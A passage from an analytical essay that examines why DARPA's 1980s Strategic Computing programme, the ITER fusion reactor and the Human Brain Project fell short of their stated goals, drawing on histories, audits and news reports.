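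In *ARPA and SCI* (2018), a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern Branwen gives a similar explanation and adds that expert systems worked on symbols and were hard to extend to raw images or sound. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the research at Teknowledge, gradually lowered his expectations. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, he gave the goal as 10,000 rules or more and a hundredfold increase in speed. In his 1992 revision, he predicted no speeds and said the field lacked a theory of how to make rule-based systems larger while keeping them intelligible. In 1993 he wrote that the existing technology had "no hope" of producing a general, human-like intelligence.

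Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987, had doubted expert systems from the start. He argued that the successful ones worked because of clever programming for narrow tasks, not because of any general principle of reasoning. If he was right, there was little to put in a generic shell. He cut spending on AI and made both companies finish by 1990.

### Speech and vision

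Speech recognition and computer vision both turn a messy signal into a description, but speech recognition advanced much further. Researchers reduced spoken English to 48 sounds plus silence. They used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique, to estimate how likely each sequence of words was to produce the microphone signal. They used other statistics to estimate how likely those words were to follow one another. The program multiplied the two probabilities and chose the sequence with the highest product.

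For example, "right" and "write" sound identical, so a program cannot tell them apart by sound alone. But suppose that "right" follows "turn" once in every 50 cases and "write" only once in every 50,000. The program will then rate "turn right" a thousand times more likely, without anyone having given it a rule about grammar. Since programs could estimate such probabilities from examples, larger collections of speech and faster computers directly improved the results. DARPA also gave the research groups the same speech samples and compared their accuracy every year, so everyone could see which methods worked.

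Vision researchers had no such short list of basic elements. David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) had encouraged many of them to think that a general theory, based on cues such as shading, texture and edges, was within reach once computers were fast enough. Computers were soon fast enough to handle the data, but nobody found a method for interpreting it nearly as quickly and accurately as people do. By 1987 DARPA had dropped its 1993 goal of reconnaissance in changing surroundings. Roland and Shiman report that there was less optimism about vision in the early 1990s than ten years earlier.

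They also write that speech recognition exceeded the numerical targets of the 1983 plan, but their own figures only partly support this. The plan's target for 1988 was a vocabulary of 1,000 words, in low noise and with a program that adapted to its speaker. In 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words with 95% accuracy for any speaker, but at "ten times real time", which normally means ten seconds of computing for every second of speech. By autumn 1989 the Sphinx system reached 94% accuracy at close to the speed of speech. If speed counts, that was about a year late, but Sphinx exceeded the target in one way because it did not have to adapt to each speaker.

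Speech recognition results were worse in noise. The target for 1989 was to recognise 200 words from any speaker in severe noise. Texas Instruments had put a 200-word system into F-16 fighters for pilots to try, but in 1990 the research programme as a whole still could not handle speech in noisy, stressful conditions.

The most ambitious speech target was to recognise 10,000 words from any speaker in moderate noise in 1992. Roland and Shiman write that such systems were "up and running" by the end of the programme, but give no error rate there. They also report that in 1990 Charles Wayne, the manager of speech research, was aiming for 5,000 words by 1993. Wayne wanted the system to understand spontaneous speech, which is harder than recognising carefully read sentences, so the two aims are not strictly comparable. Still, it is hard to see why he would choose 5,000 words if he expected to have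 10,000 a year earlier. A commercial program, Dragon Dictate, recognised 30,000 words, but only after adapting to one speaker and at 30 words a minute. Speech research probably met its vocabulary targets in quiet conditions, at least up to 1,000 words, and missed its targets for noise.

Programs that dealt with written English also did well, as long as the subject was narrow. One could process navy reports of equipment failures, starting with broken air compressors.

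### Computers, chips and a logistics planner

Parallel computing went further than DARPA had planned. The 1983 target was a machine with 1,000 processors. By 1987 the company Thinking Machines was selling its second Connection Machine, which had about 65,000 very simple processors. On large problems it performed between 2 billion and 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. DARPA placed at least 16 of these machines with researchers and the armed services. It also paid for several rival designs, including one from Intel that set a speed record in May 1991.

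The Connection Machines were hard to program. One student described the road to doing so as "littered with the bodies of graduate students", and many of the machines seem to have stood idle for lack of software. Danny Hillis had designed the Connection Machine for AI, but it turned out to suit numerical work much better. Scientific calculations often divide naturally into thousands of similar parts. A weather model, for instance, can give each processor its own region of the atmosphere. Most symbolic reasoning in AI proceeds step by step, so extra processors have to wait for the previous step to finish. Its maker, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994, a year after Strategic Computing ended.

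MOSIS, a chip-making service, attracted less attention but was very useful. A production run for a single experimental chip is expensive, so MOSIS combined designs from many researchers and students into shared batches. Branwen reports that a user could email a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars, and that MOSIS handled 1,880 projects at its peak in 1989. Developers of several parallel computers relied on it. Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit, because it helped to pay for a service that DARPA had already started.

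DARPA transferred its research on gallium arsenide chips to the missile-defence programme early on. The material resists radiation, but Alic wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that most observers thought DARPA had turned to it because the Pentagon had given another programme a near-monopoly on silicon chip research. Gallium arsenide found a small niche but never replaced silicon.

The application with the most striking reputation, an expert system called DART, was not in the 1983 plan. DARPA paid for it in about 1990 to help military planners with transport. The planners had to choose ships and aircraft, decide how to load them and predict where bottlenecks would occur, which took days or weeks by hand. DART cut this to hours, and in 1990 the army used it to help move a corps from Germany to the Persian Gulf.

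The army relied on DART for a large and urgent operation, which is good evidence that it was useful. DART is also often said to have repaid the whole cost of DARPA's AI research, but the evidence for that is weaker. Branwen traced the claim to a 2002 article by Hedberg, which attributes it to Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time of the operation. Reis said that DART had paid back 30 years of investment in AI within a few months, but he was not a neutral judge, and the quotation includes no calculation. Even if the claim is true, Branwen writes, it may mainly show how expensive wars are, how badly the Pentagon had previously planned its transport, or how little DARPA had spent on AI.

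### How machine intelligence dropped out of the plan

DARPA never announced that it had given up on machine intelligence. In late 1987 Stephen Squires, who managed the research on parallel computers, proposed a programme to build a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. The programme was structured like Strategic Computing, but the machine was meant mainly for scientific and engineering calculations such as aircraft design. Schwartz supported it because he preferred to fund whatever was already advancing. In 1989 Squires wrote a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing, which DARPA never published. The plan no longer gave machine intelligence its own layer of the pyramid and instead included it under "software".

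Meanwhile several federal agencies, including DARPA, were preparing a national programme in high-performance computing, which became law in December 1991. Its "grand challenges" included predicting the climate and designing drugs. Roland and Shiman argue that its planners chose problems to suit the computers Squires already had, the reverse of the 1983 plan's method.

By then Strategic Computing was easy to overlook. DARPA published no annual report on it after 1988, and in March 1990 its director, Craig Fields, testified on the budget without mentioning the program by name. Cooper, Kahn and Conway had all left in 1985, so the managers who would have had to explain the missing results had not made the promises. The original reasons for urgency had also faded, since Japan's Fifth Generation had not overtaken American computing and the Cold War was over. Members of Congress who cared about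 computing were more interested in supercomputers and networks, and DARPA was making good progress with supercomputers.

Congress ordered an investigation of the new programme in 1993, after rival manufacturers complained that DARPA favoured Thinking Machines and Intel. Nobody asked what had become of the machines Strategic Computing had promised, which would see, converse and reason. In May, government auditors confirmed that the agency had made no major purchases from the two companies' competitors, and criticised it for overemphasising hardware when the software was still primitive. Squires lost his post that August.

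DARPA was probably sensible to move money from expert systems to parallel computers, given what it had learned by 1987. But it could still have reported on the original targets. Because it did not, later planners had no official record of which 1983 estimates had been wrong, or by how much.

### Was the failure one of management or of technology?

The programme's failures do not match its budget cuts, which some insiders blamed. In 1986 Congress and the White House cut defence research, leaving Strategic Computing with about $104 million that year instead of the $142 million it had requested. Computer architecture lost the most, falling from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, yet it later produced the programme's most visible success. AI funding fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, then rose to $22.9 million the next year. Funding for expert systems rose until 1988.

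Roland and Shiman blame the failure on a lack of "connection", meaning that DARPA never got the parts of the programme to work as one system. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it. Ronald Ohlander, who had managed the AI research, made the most direct attempt in 1985. Under his plan, one contractor in each field of AI would combine the other contractors' programs into a complete system and deliver it to the application projects about every two years.

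Carnegie Mellon took on this job for vision. The other groups had written their programs in different languages for different computers, and usually tested them only in the laboratory. Most did not work well on a moving vehicle. The Carnegie Mellon researchers seem to have made sincere efforts to use these programs, but found it easier to write their own.

The historians Roland and Shiman see a deeper problem than poor coordination, which is that no plan could settle in advance how components that nobody had yet invented would fit together. DARPA sensibly paid for many different approaches because it could not tell which would succeed, but the more the approaches differed, the harder it was to combine their results. Roland and Shiman conclude that, for research at such an early stage, an agency should develop a broad range of capabilities and leave the integration to others, which is close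 to what Kahn had wanted in 1982.

Branwen thinks this gives managers too much importance. On this view, expert systems and autonomous robots failed because they did not work, were too hard or needed computing power that did not yet exist, and no reorganisation could have changed that. The neural networks that later succeeded at vision and speech needed computers and datasets thousands of times larger than those of the 1980s. Branwen argues that an agency like DARPA can speed up a technology that is nearly ready but cannot create a whole field before its time. Roland and Shiman nearly agree, writing that the programme went where the technology allowed.

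Branwen makes the stronger case on the main question. Integration cannot have been the chief obstacle to machine intelligence, because two of the most important components, general vision and the generic expert system, never worked well enough on their own. Better managers would not have produced adequate versions of either by 1993.

Managers did affect how much the armed services got for their money, though. The navy's developers worked beside the people who would use their software, while the army's vehicle had no committed user. DARPA redirected the Pilot's Associate just after its best result, and it largely passed over neural networks when choosing which methods to support. Carnegie Mellon's next vehicle, built with money from a different DARPA programme, used neural networks and reached 100 kilometres an hour on a highway. This suggests that some of Strategic Computing's money could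 have achieved more, but it does not show that DARPA could have met its target, because following a highway is much easier than scouting open country.

Branwen's explanation is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. In 1983 many computer designers doubted that massively parallel machines had a future, while expert systems were already in commercial use. By the mid-1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that one expert system was saving it $40 million a year. Someone judging by these signs would have concluded that expert systems were ready and parallel computers were the gamble.

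## Why is ITER so late and over budget?

When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to start in 2016. They now expect it to start in 2034, even though physicists understood tokamaks far better in 2006 than AI researchers understood vision or reasoning in 1983.

### How a tokamak works

ITER's fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, they produce a helium nucleus and a neutron, which fly apart with a great deal of energy. The fuel nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so the gas must be very hot for them to collide fast enough to fuse. At such temperatures the electrons separate from the nuclei, and the gas becomes a plasma, a mixture of charged particles.

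No solid container could hold this plasma, but magnetic fields can confine it because charged particles spiral tightly around field lines. In a tokamak, large coils around the ring-shaped vessel bend the field lines into closed loops, leaving no open ends for particles to escape through. The field is stronger near the hole in the middle of the ring, which makes particles drift towards the wall. To counter this, another set of coils, the central solenoid, drives an electric current through the plasma. This current twists the field lines into spirals. A particle that follows a spiral drifts away from the centre of the plasma on one part of its path and back towards it on another, so most of the drift cancels out.

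ITER is so large mainly because a larger plasma loses its heat more slowly. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the machine has nearly ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing tokamaks. The coils around the ring have a cold mass of more than 6,000 tonnes and will store 41 gigajoules of energy. The previous record holder, a magnet at the CERN particle physics laboratory, has a cold mass of 370 tonnes and stores about 1 gigajoule.

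Physicists call the ratio of fusion power to heating power Q. ITER's goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, in pulses of 400 seconds. Later, it should reach a Q of 5 in steady operation.

At a Q of 10, the plasma would mostly heat itself. The helium nucleus carries about a fifth of each reaction's energy, and because it is charged, it stays in the magnetic field and warms the plasma. The neutron, which has no charge, carries the rest into the wall. At 500 megawatts of fusion power, the helium would provide about 100 megawatts of heat, twice as much as the heaters. At the record Q of 0.67, it provided only about 0.13 megawatts for each megawatt from the heaters. No tokamak has produced a plasma that mostly heats itself, so physicists cannot be sure how one will behave.

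Q leaves out much of the electricity that ITER would use, including what the heaters waste and what powers the pumps and the refrigerators that keep the magnets at about −269 °C. World Nuclear News reports that ITER may need an additional 300 megawatts of electricity while it runs. If ITER had turbines that turned 40% of its fusion power into electricity, they would generate 200 megawatts, so even at a Q of 10 the machine would use more electricity than it made. A power plant would need a higher Q or more efficient equipment, and it would have to run for months at a time.

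### The official dates and prices

The project began in 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at a summit to develop fusion energy. In 1997, engineers from Europe, Japan, Russia and the United States finished a detailed design for a machine with about three times the fusion power of the present one. The United States withdrew the next year because of the price. The remaining partners then scaled down the design and halved the estimated cost. The United States returned in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined, but the partners spent 18 months deadlocked over where to build the reactor.

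In the table below, the dates and prices up to 2012 come from a timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, and the later ones come from ITER. A dash marks a figure missing from both sources.

| Plan | Start of operation | Deuterium-tritium operation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, 1998 | – | – | €10 billion |
| Reduced design, 2001 | – | – | €5 billion |
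| Agreement of 2006 | 2016 | – | – |
| Revisions of 2010–2012 | 2019, then 2020 | – | about €15 billion |
| Baseline of 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | – |
| Baseline of 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more than before |

Science (2014) reported that ITER's expected completion date had moved from 2016 to 2018 and then to 2020, but World Nuclear News gives 2018 as the original target for first plasma.

If the original start date was 2016, the start slipped by 18 years between 2006 and 2024, an average of one year per year. The reactor was ten years from starting when the members signed the agreement in 2006, and still was in 2024. (If the original date was 2018, the average is about 0.9.) The slippage was faster after 2012. The start slipped by four years between 2006 and 2012 (0.7 per year), five years between 2012 and 2016 (1.25 per year), and nine years between 2016 and 2024 (about 1.1 per year).

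ITER's members signed the agreement in 2006, but engineers did not finish the detailed design until 2010. By then the 2001 cost estimate had roughly tripled. Much of the early "overrun" was therefore the difference between the estimates for a rough design and a complete one, and the members had committed to the project before they knew the higher figure.

### A delay of nine years, four or none

The length of the delay announced in 2024 depends on the milestone.

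| Milestone | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years |
| Deuterium-deuterium operation | about 2035 | 2035 | about none |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

The European Commission could therefore write in its *Ex-ante Evaluation* (2025) that there was "no delay" for deuterium-deuterium operation, although it dates that step to 2036. Fusing deuterium alone releases little power, but it produces some neutrons and so tests the machine under nuclear conditions.

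The start date slipped more than the other milestones because ITER will now start with a more complete machine. Under the 2016 baseline, the first plasma would have carried only 100,000 amperes, 1/150 of the full current. Crews would then have needed four more stages of assembly to add parts such as the divertor, which takes the greatest heat, and the shield blocks that protect the vessel. In the new plan, 27 months of research directly follow the start.

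The four-year delay to deuterium-tritium operation is the fairest single measure of how late ITER is, because that operation is the machine's purpose and the milestone's definition has changed least. It has still changed slightly. *The ITER Project* (Becoulet, 2024), a set of slides presented for the director-general, describes a first deuterium-tritium phase that aims for a Q of 10 but exposes the machine to only about 1% of the neutrons in the project's specification, with full exposure coming later.

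The four years are also the difference between two forecasts, and nobody will know the real delay until ITER burns tritium. In the eight years between the two baselines, the planned start of deuterium-tritium operation slipped by half a year per year. If it kept slipping at this rate, each year of work would bring the start only six months closer, so the 15 years from 2024 to 2039 would become 30 and operation would begin in 2054. Two baselines are too few to establish a trend, but the calculation shows how much the start date depends on whether ITER has corrected the causes of the earlier delays.

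### Parts from seven members

Every member wanted its own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so the 2006 agreement divided the components among the members. Each set up a "domestic agency" to place contracts with its industry. The central ITER Organization, in France, took charge of the overall design and assembly. Science reported that six countries were making superconducting cable for the magnets, and that Korea and Europe were each building part of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma.

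The vessel has nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres high and weighing 440 tonnes. Europe was originally responsible for seven of them and Korea for two. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, a commentary from that period, warned that the two contractors used different manufacturing techniques and different tolerances (the errors in shape they allowed). Each also had to build its own mock-ups to prove its methods. Any change to one component forced changes in others, so the ITER Organization, the members and the suppliers kept sending designs back and forth, which had already cost tens of millions of euros.

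In 2016 Korea took over two of Europe's vacuum vessel sectors. It delivered its four sectors between 2020 and November 2024. Europe's last sector arrived in October 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Under the 2016 baseline, the vessel should have been finished and holding a plasma ten months before that delivery.

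This does not prove that the European factories alone would have made ITER miss the 2025 date, because once ITER had given up that date, nobody needed the last sector so soon. But to meet it, the factories would have had to deliver several years earlier than they did, since attaching magnets to the sectors, placing them and welding them together takes years.

Dividing the work this way was inefficient, but the project might not have existed without it. The United States had already left once over the cost, and governments find it easier to pay for a reactor in France when much of the money goes to factories at home. The planners of the 2006 schedule can fairly be criticized, though, because they knew about this arrangement and did not allow enough time for it.

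### A weak central organisation

The agreement requires an outside assessment of ITER's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the one completed in 2013. The ITER Council, which represents the members, restricted the report to a small group, but the summary leaked. "The project is in a malaise and could drift out of control," the assessors wrote, as quoted in Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). They called the leadership weak and thought it lacked urgency.

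Many of the problems came from the agreement itself. The council's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block one. When a domestic agency disagreed with the central managers, it sometimes bypassed them and went to its government's delegates on the council. The nationalities of the staff had to reflect each member's share of the funding, which led to too many senior managers. Japan got the right to name the first director-general as compensation for losing the contest to host the reactor.

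Osamu Motojima, then the director-general, said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified people because of their nationality. Robert Iotti, who chaired the council from January 2014, replied that Motojima could have appointed them but had not always resisted political pressure. Still, Iotti conceded to Science that inefficiencies "were built in with the full consent of the parties".

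These disputes delayed construction. In June 2013 work on the reactor's circular foundations stopped because of disagreements about the design and did not resume for eight months. Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013) described a study in which the consultants Ernst & Young judged that the European agency had been "not fit for operation" when it became independent in 2007.

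In early 2014 ITER's official date for first plasma was still 2020, but Iotti admitted that the project lacked a believable schedule. Physics Today reported that 2023 was widely considered more realistic, but ITER missed that date too.

In February 2014 the council approved reforms responding to all of the assessors' recommendations. Bernard Bigot became director-general in March 2015, and the 2016 baseline followed. The start date then slipped by another nine years, so the reforms did not solve the problem by themselves. They may have come too late to prevent much of it, because factories had begun making the vessel sectors years earlier.

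### Sectors that did not fit and pipes that cracked

The most expensive known technical faults appeared after assembly had begun. Before crews lower a vessel sector into the reactor pit, they join it to two of the large magnet coils and a thermal shield, cooled panels that protect the very cold magnets from the warmer vessel. The assembled "sector module" is as tall as a five-storey building. The first one took 18 months to assemble and went into the pit in May 2022. Crews removed it for repair fourteen months later, according to ITER's *Sector module insertion*.

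One fault was in the shape of the sectors. Factories make each one from four segments, with more than 1.6 kilometres of welds. A weld shrinks as it cools and pulls the surrounding metal out of line, but a sector 14 metres high must match its design to within a few millimetres. Where the edges of neighbouring sectors were misshapen, the gap between them was too uneven for the welding robots. The repair was to add metal to the edges and machine them to the correct shape. In July 2024 this work was under way on one sector and about to begin on another.

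The other fault was in the thermal shields, where engineers found cracks in the cooling pipes. The shields sit between the vessel and the magnets, where a leak would be hard to reach once the machine was complete. ITER therefore had to repair or remake the panels before using them, and take apart the module where some were already installed.

Crews did not install another module until April 2025, almost three years after the first, and the pit then held one module, as it had in May 2022.

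Both faults were of a known kind, since engineers know that welding distorts steel and that pipes can crack. ITER's unusual size and fine tolerances made both problems harder, and the organisation made them worse by failing to catch them before the first module was in the pit. ITER itself mentions quality problems in "design, manufacturing, and project culture".

### The regulator, the pandemic and the new wall

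In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. The neutrons from fusion pass through the vessel and make the surrounding materials radioactive, so the building must shield the people who work there. Mistakes would be very difficult to correct once crews have welded the vessel together.

The halt itself probably caused little delay, since crews were installing the first module by May and the repairs would soon have stopped work anyway. It may have affected the later plan more. ITER now seeks approval in stages and will use the low-neutron phase of deuterium-tritium operation to measure where the radiation goes before it asks to run at full exposure. This is slower, but it replaces some of the calculations in the safety case with measurements. The regulator has helped the schedule by agreeing to exempt the vacuum vessel from French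 rules for pressure equipment, as ITER (2026) reported after a council meeting in June.

The Covid-19 pandemic closed some of the factories that supplied ITER, delayed shipping and made it hard to send inspectors to check parts. It added to the delay, but it cannot be the main cause, because the start date had already slipped by nine years between 2006 and 2016. ITER also announced in October 2020, about seven months after the first lockdowns in Europe, that it could no longer meet the 2025 date. Seven months of disruption would not have ruled out a date five years away if the schedule had contained a reasonable reserve.

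ITER does not list among the causes of the delay its change from beryllium to tungsten for the first wall, the surface that faces the plasma. A few stray beryllium atoms do little harm in the plasma because they are light, while the much heavier tungsten atoms can radiate away a lot of its heat. But tungsten withstands heat and erosion better, and designers of fusion power plants would have learned less from a beryllium wall because they do not plan to use beryllium.

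Because of the change, ITER will begin with a temporary, "sacrificial" wall and will install more heating equipment than it had planned. Pietro Barabaschi, the director-general since 2022, said results from other tokamaks with tungsten gave him confidence that ITER could still reach a Q of 10, but if he is wrong, the consequences will appear in the 2030s.

### Physics, engineering or organisation?

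Almost none of the delay so far has come from plasma physics, because ITER has not yet contained a plasma. Even if it starts on time in 2034, ITER could still take longer than planned to reach a Q of 10 if the plasma behaves unexpectedly.

Organisational problems seem to have caused most of the delay before 2016. Few parts had reached the site, and the documented problems were an unfinished design, a slow council and quarrels between the central organisation and the domestic agencies. Steve Cowley, then head of the British fusion laboratory at Culham, pointed out that ITER had to create a project, a design, a laboratory and an institutional culture all at once.

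Engineering mattered more after 2016, because companies were making parts that nobody had made before. Even then, it is hard to separate the engineering problems from the decision to split the work among manufacturers. A single manufacturer might also have produced distorted sectors, but it would have used one set of tolerances and could have applied the lessons of the first sector to the next eight. ITER also attributes the delay partly to planning that was "too optimistic". Barabaschi told reporters that ITER could have foreseen some of the difficulties in manufacturing and assembly "a little bit better", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024).

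Private fusion companies have no council of seven governments, but they have missed target dates too, so private management evidently does not prevent delays, though it may shorten them. In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, planned to have its SPARC tokamak running in 2025, and it later moved its target for a Q above 1 to 2027. Helion Energy, another American company, said in 2021 that its Polaris machine would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but it did not do so that year. These delays are much shorter than ITER's, but the machines are also much smaller and the plans more recent. Science|Business reported in 2024 that some private companies expected to sell fusion power at commercial prices by 2040. Barabaschi was "very sceptical", because he thought that even a proven fusion reactor would not be ready for commercial use by then.

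### Why nobody agrees on the cost

In 2024 ITER put the additional cost of the new baseline at €5 billion, a figure the members were still reviewing. Barabaschi declined to give a total. A total is difficult to give partly because ITER keeps its accounts in a virtual currency, the "ITER unit of account", in which each component has an agreed value. If a member agrees to supply a component valued at 100 units and the factory spends twice as much as expected, the member still receives credit for 100 units. Its taxpayers pay the difference, and ITER's total does not change.

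In 2014 the US Department of Energy's estimates of the cost of its 9.1% share of ITER ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. The American project office produced the lower figure, which included $1 billion for an expected delay of three to four years. A separate office that reviews the department's projects produced the higher one, mainly because it correctly expected the schedule to slip further and wanted a larger reserve.

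Dividing these amounts by 9.1% gives between $43 billion and $71 billion for the whole of ITER. In the same year, Science reported an estimated cost of at least €16 billion, then about $22 billion. The scaled-up American figures are two to three times as high, but they are not a reliable estimate of the total, because the 9.1% is a share of agreed values and other members may make their components more cheaply than American companies.

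European figures also suggest a higher cost than the €22 billion that Voltgrid News, citing the nuclear news agency NucNet, gives for the project. The European auditors recently estimated the EU's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, and the EU pays about 45% of the construction costs. At that proportion, the total would be about €57 billion. This calculation is rough too, because the European estimate may cover a longer period and more than construction. Still, one member's contribution cannot exceed the cost of the whole project, so the €22 billion must leave out much of what governments will pay.

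Delay also increases the cost under any accounting method, because the project must keep paying staff and maintaining the site. Iotti said in 2014 that ITER needed a schedule before it could discuss cost. Any total published today is therefore only as reliable as the 2034 and 2039 dates.

### The position in late 2026

Assembly has gone well since April 2025. Crews installed three sector modules that year, and early in 2026 ITER planned to install four more by the end of the year. According to ITER (2026), crews completed the sixth module overall on 28 July, almost six months ahead of the 2024 baseline. The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November.

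The November lift was the most difficult so far because the module had to fit between two others. The module and its lifting equipment weighed about 1,400 tonnes. Crews lowered it 140 millimetres further out than its final position, where the wedge-shaped gap is wider, and paused regularly to let it stop swaying. Even so, the clearance at the side fell to 48 millimetres. The operation took about 24 hours, compared with 30 for the easier lift in July, so the crews are evidently improving. ITER had planned to install the last module in December 2027 and now expects to do so by the middle of that year.

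Other work is also on schedule. ITER (2025) reported that its schedule and cost performance indices were both above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, which means that the completed work was worth more than the work planned by that date and cost less than budgeted. Such averages can hide a serious delay, because a project may finish many easy tasks early while one essential component is late. The six months are more meaningful because the modules are on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date.

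This is good evidence that ITER has repaired the early faults and can now carry out a difficult operation repeatedly, but much weaker evidence that the reactor will start in 2034. ITER drew up the baseline after it had discovered the distorted sectors and cracked pipes, so it could allow time for them. The lead did not grow between July and November, staying at about six months. Only two modules remain, and after that the crews' experience with these lifts will be of little use.

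The next job is new to them. Twelve robots must weld the nine sectors into an airtight ring without distorting it (Hochwarth, 2026, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*). Crews must then install the shield blocks, the divertor and the temporary wall, cool the magnets, and test everything together. More faults in the sectors may appear when the robots start to join them, just as earlier ones appeared only after the first module was in place.

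Politics could also interfere with the project. Russia is still a member, and Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for the EU, which has sanctioned Russia but relies on its expertise and technology for ITER. All of the large components have reached the site, so a break with one member would do less damage now than a few years ago.

ITER took about four years to admit publicly that it could not meet the 2016 baseline. Four years after the 2024 baseline is 2028, when crews should be welding the vessel or fitting its interior. If ITER is still six months ahead of schedule then, the 2034 date will be much more credible.

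## What did the Human Brain Project promise, and why did neuroscientists object?

At a conference in Oxford in July 2009, Henry Markram promised a human brain within ten years. He said it was "not impossible to build a brain" and that, if his team succeeded, they would send a hologram to speak at the same conference a decade later. He was serious about the brain, though he may have meant the hologram partly as a joke.

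Markram's talk, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, drew on four years of work at the Blue Brain Project, which he had founded in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). The researchers were using a supercomputer contributed by IBM to simulate one neocortical column of a rat, a tiny piece of the brain's outer layer with about 10,000 neurons (nerve cells). Markram called this a proof of concept and said his team was scaling it up to the human brain.

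### Markram's promise and the consortium's

In 2010 Markram and his partners entered a European competition for research funding, and their written promises were more careful than his talk. The Human Brain Project's six-page proposal, issued that October, said its main goal was "to pave the way to simulating the complete human brain", without giving a date. It also said the project would "completely solve" the technological problems of simulating a brain down to its molecules. By 2012 the project was saying in a summary that its goal was to "lay the technical foundation" for a new kind of computer-based brain research. That summary mentioned new treatments and brain-like computers, but not a simulated brain.

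The goal of simulating the brain reappeared when the project won European funding. EPFL's *The Human Brain Project Wins Top European Science Funding* (2013) described the goal as "to reconstruct the brain, piece by piece", in supercomputer models. The grant agreement for the first phase required much less. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research grants, the consortium had to deliver first versions of six computing platforms, covering brain data, brain simulation, supercomputing, medical records, neuromorphic computers and robots that brain models could control.

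In the Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A* (2014), Daniel Pasini, a European Commission official who followed the project, said the platforms would be "designed to allow" simulation of a whole mouse brain by 2020 and a whole human brain by 2024.

Markram alone promised the hologram and set the 2019 deadline, while the consortium had contracted to build the platforms. The 2024 date is harder to attribute, because Pasini was describing the project's roadmap, but a platform could be "designed to allow" a simulation that nobody ever ran. Few readers would have noticed the difference, and the project benefited from the more exciting interpretation.

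### How the competition rewarded bold goals

The Commission began planning its "flagship" competition in 2009, partly because it feared that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing. Each winner would get about €1 billion over ten years, roughly half from the Commission and the rest from national governments and other sources. Six candidates received money to develop full proposals. Markram was not the only ambitious applicant. According to FLAG-ERA's *FLAG ERA JTC 2017 HBP* (2016), the six included "Guardian Angels for a Smarter Planet" and "Robot Companions for Citizens".

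A jury of 25 experts chose the winners. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It* (2015) reports that the Commission kept the jurors' names secret, and that at least one was a neuroscientist but the others came from different fields. Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, told the magazine how the promises had grown. Someone in a meeting would ask for a more exciting text, the writers would promise more, and soon everyone was repeating the bigger promises, "even the scientists".

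A jury like this tends to favour the bolder plan because jurors from other fields can judge the value of a simulated brain nearly as well as a specialist can, but not the chance of getting one. In an invented example, jurors multiply the value of each plan's goal by its chance of success. A brain atlas is worth 10 points and has an 80% chance, so it scores 8. A simulated brain is worth 100 points, but specialists would give it a 5% chance, so it should score 5 and lose. If jurors from other fields guess 20% instead, it scores 20 and wins.

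The competition also gave doubters a reason to keep quiet. One criterion was the size of the scientific community behind a proposal, so the organisers needed many laboratories to sign up. The neuroscientists Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, admit that they and others joined the project without agreeing with "certain promises used to sell it", because they thought such an opportunity was unlikely to come again and hoped to settle the details later. Their names would have looked to a juror like an endorsement of the plan.

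The other winner, the Graphene Flagship, caused little controversy, so the prize alone cannot explain the objections to the Human Brain Project. The Flagship set out to find commercial uses for graphene, an ultra-thin form of carbon. Its researchers already had the material and needed to engineer products from it, whereas Markram's consortium first had to discover how the brain works or find a way to copy it without understanding it.

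### How to build a brain from its cells

Markram chose to copy the brain through bottom-up simulation, in which researchers model individual cells and their connections and hope that functions such as memory and vision will emerge without being programmed in. This is almost the opposite of DARPA's expert systems, whose programmers wrote down the reasoning and ignored the brain.

The work starts with recordings from living cells. A researcher takes a thin slice of rat brain, presses a fine glass pipette against a neuron, injects a small current and measures how the cell's voltage responds. With pipettes on two neurons, the researcher can make one fire and see whether the other reacts, and how strongly. In 1994, as a young researcher in Heidelberg, Markram was the first person to record from two connected neurons this way. By 2009 his group had spent 15 years cataloguing the cells of the cortex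 and had built three-dimensional digital models of tens of thousands of them.

The next step is to work out the connections. Among 10,000 neurons there are almost 100 million possible connections from one cell to another, so no laboratory can test them all. Blue Brain's researchers packed the model cells into a virtual column and found millions of places where the cells' branches met. Each could hold a synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another. But real neurons connect to only some of the cells whose branches they meet, so the researchers also needed rules, such as how often one type of cell connects to another. They estimated these rules from existing recordings of pairs of neurons.

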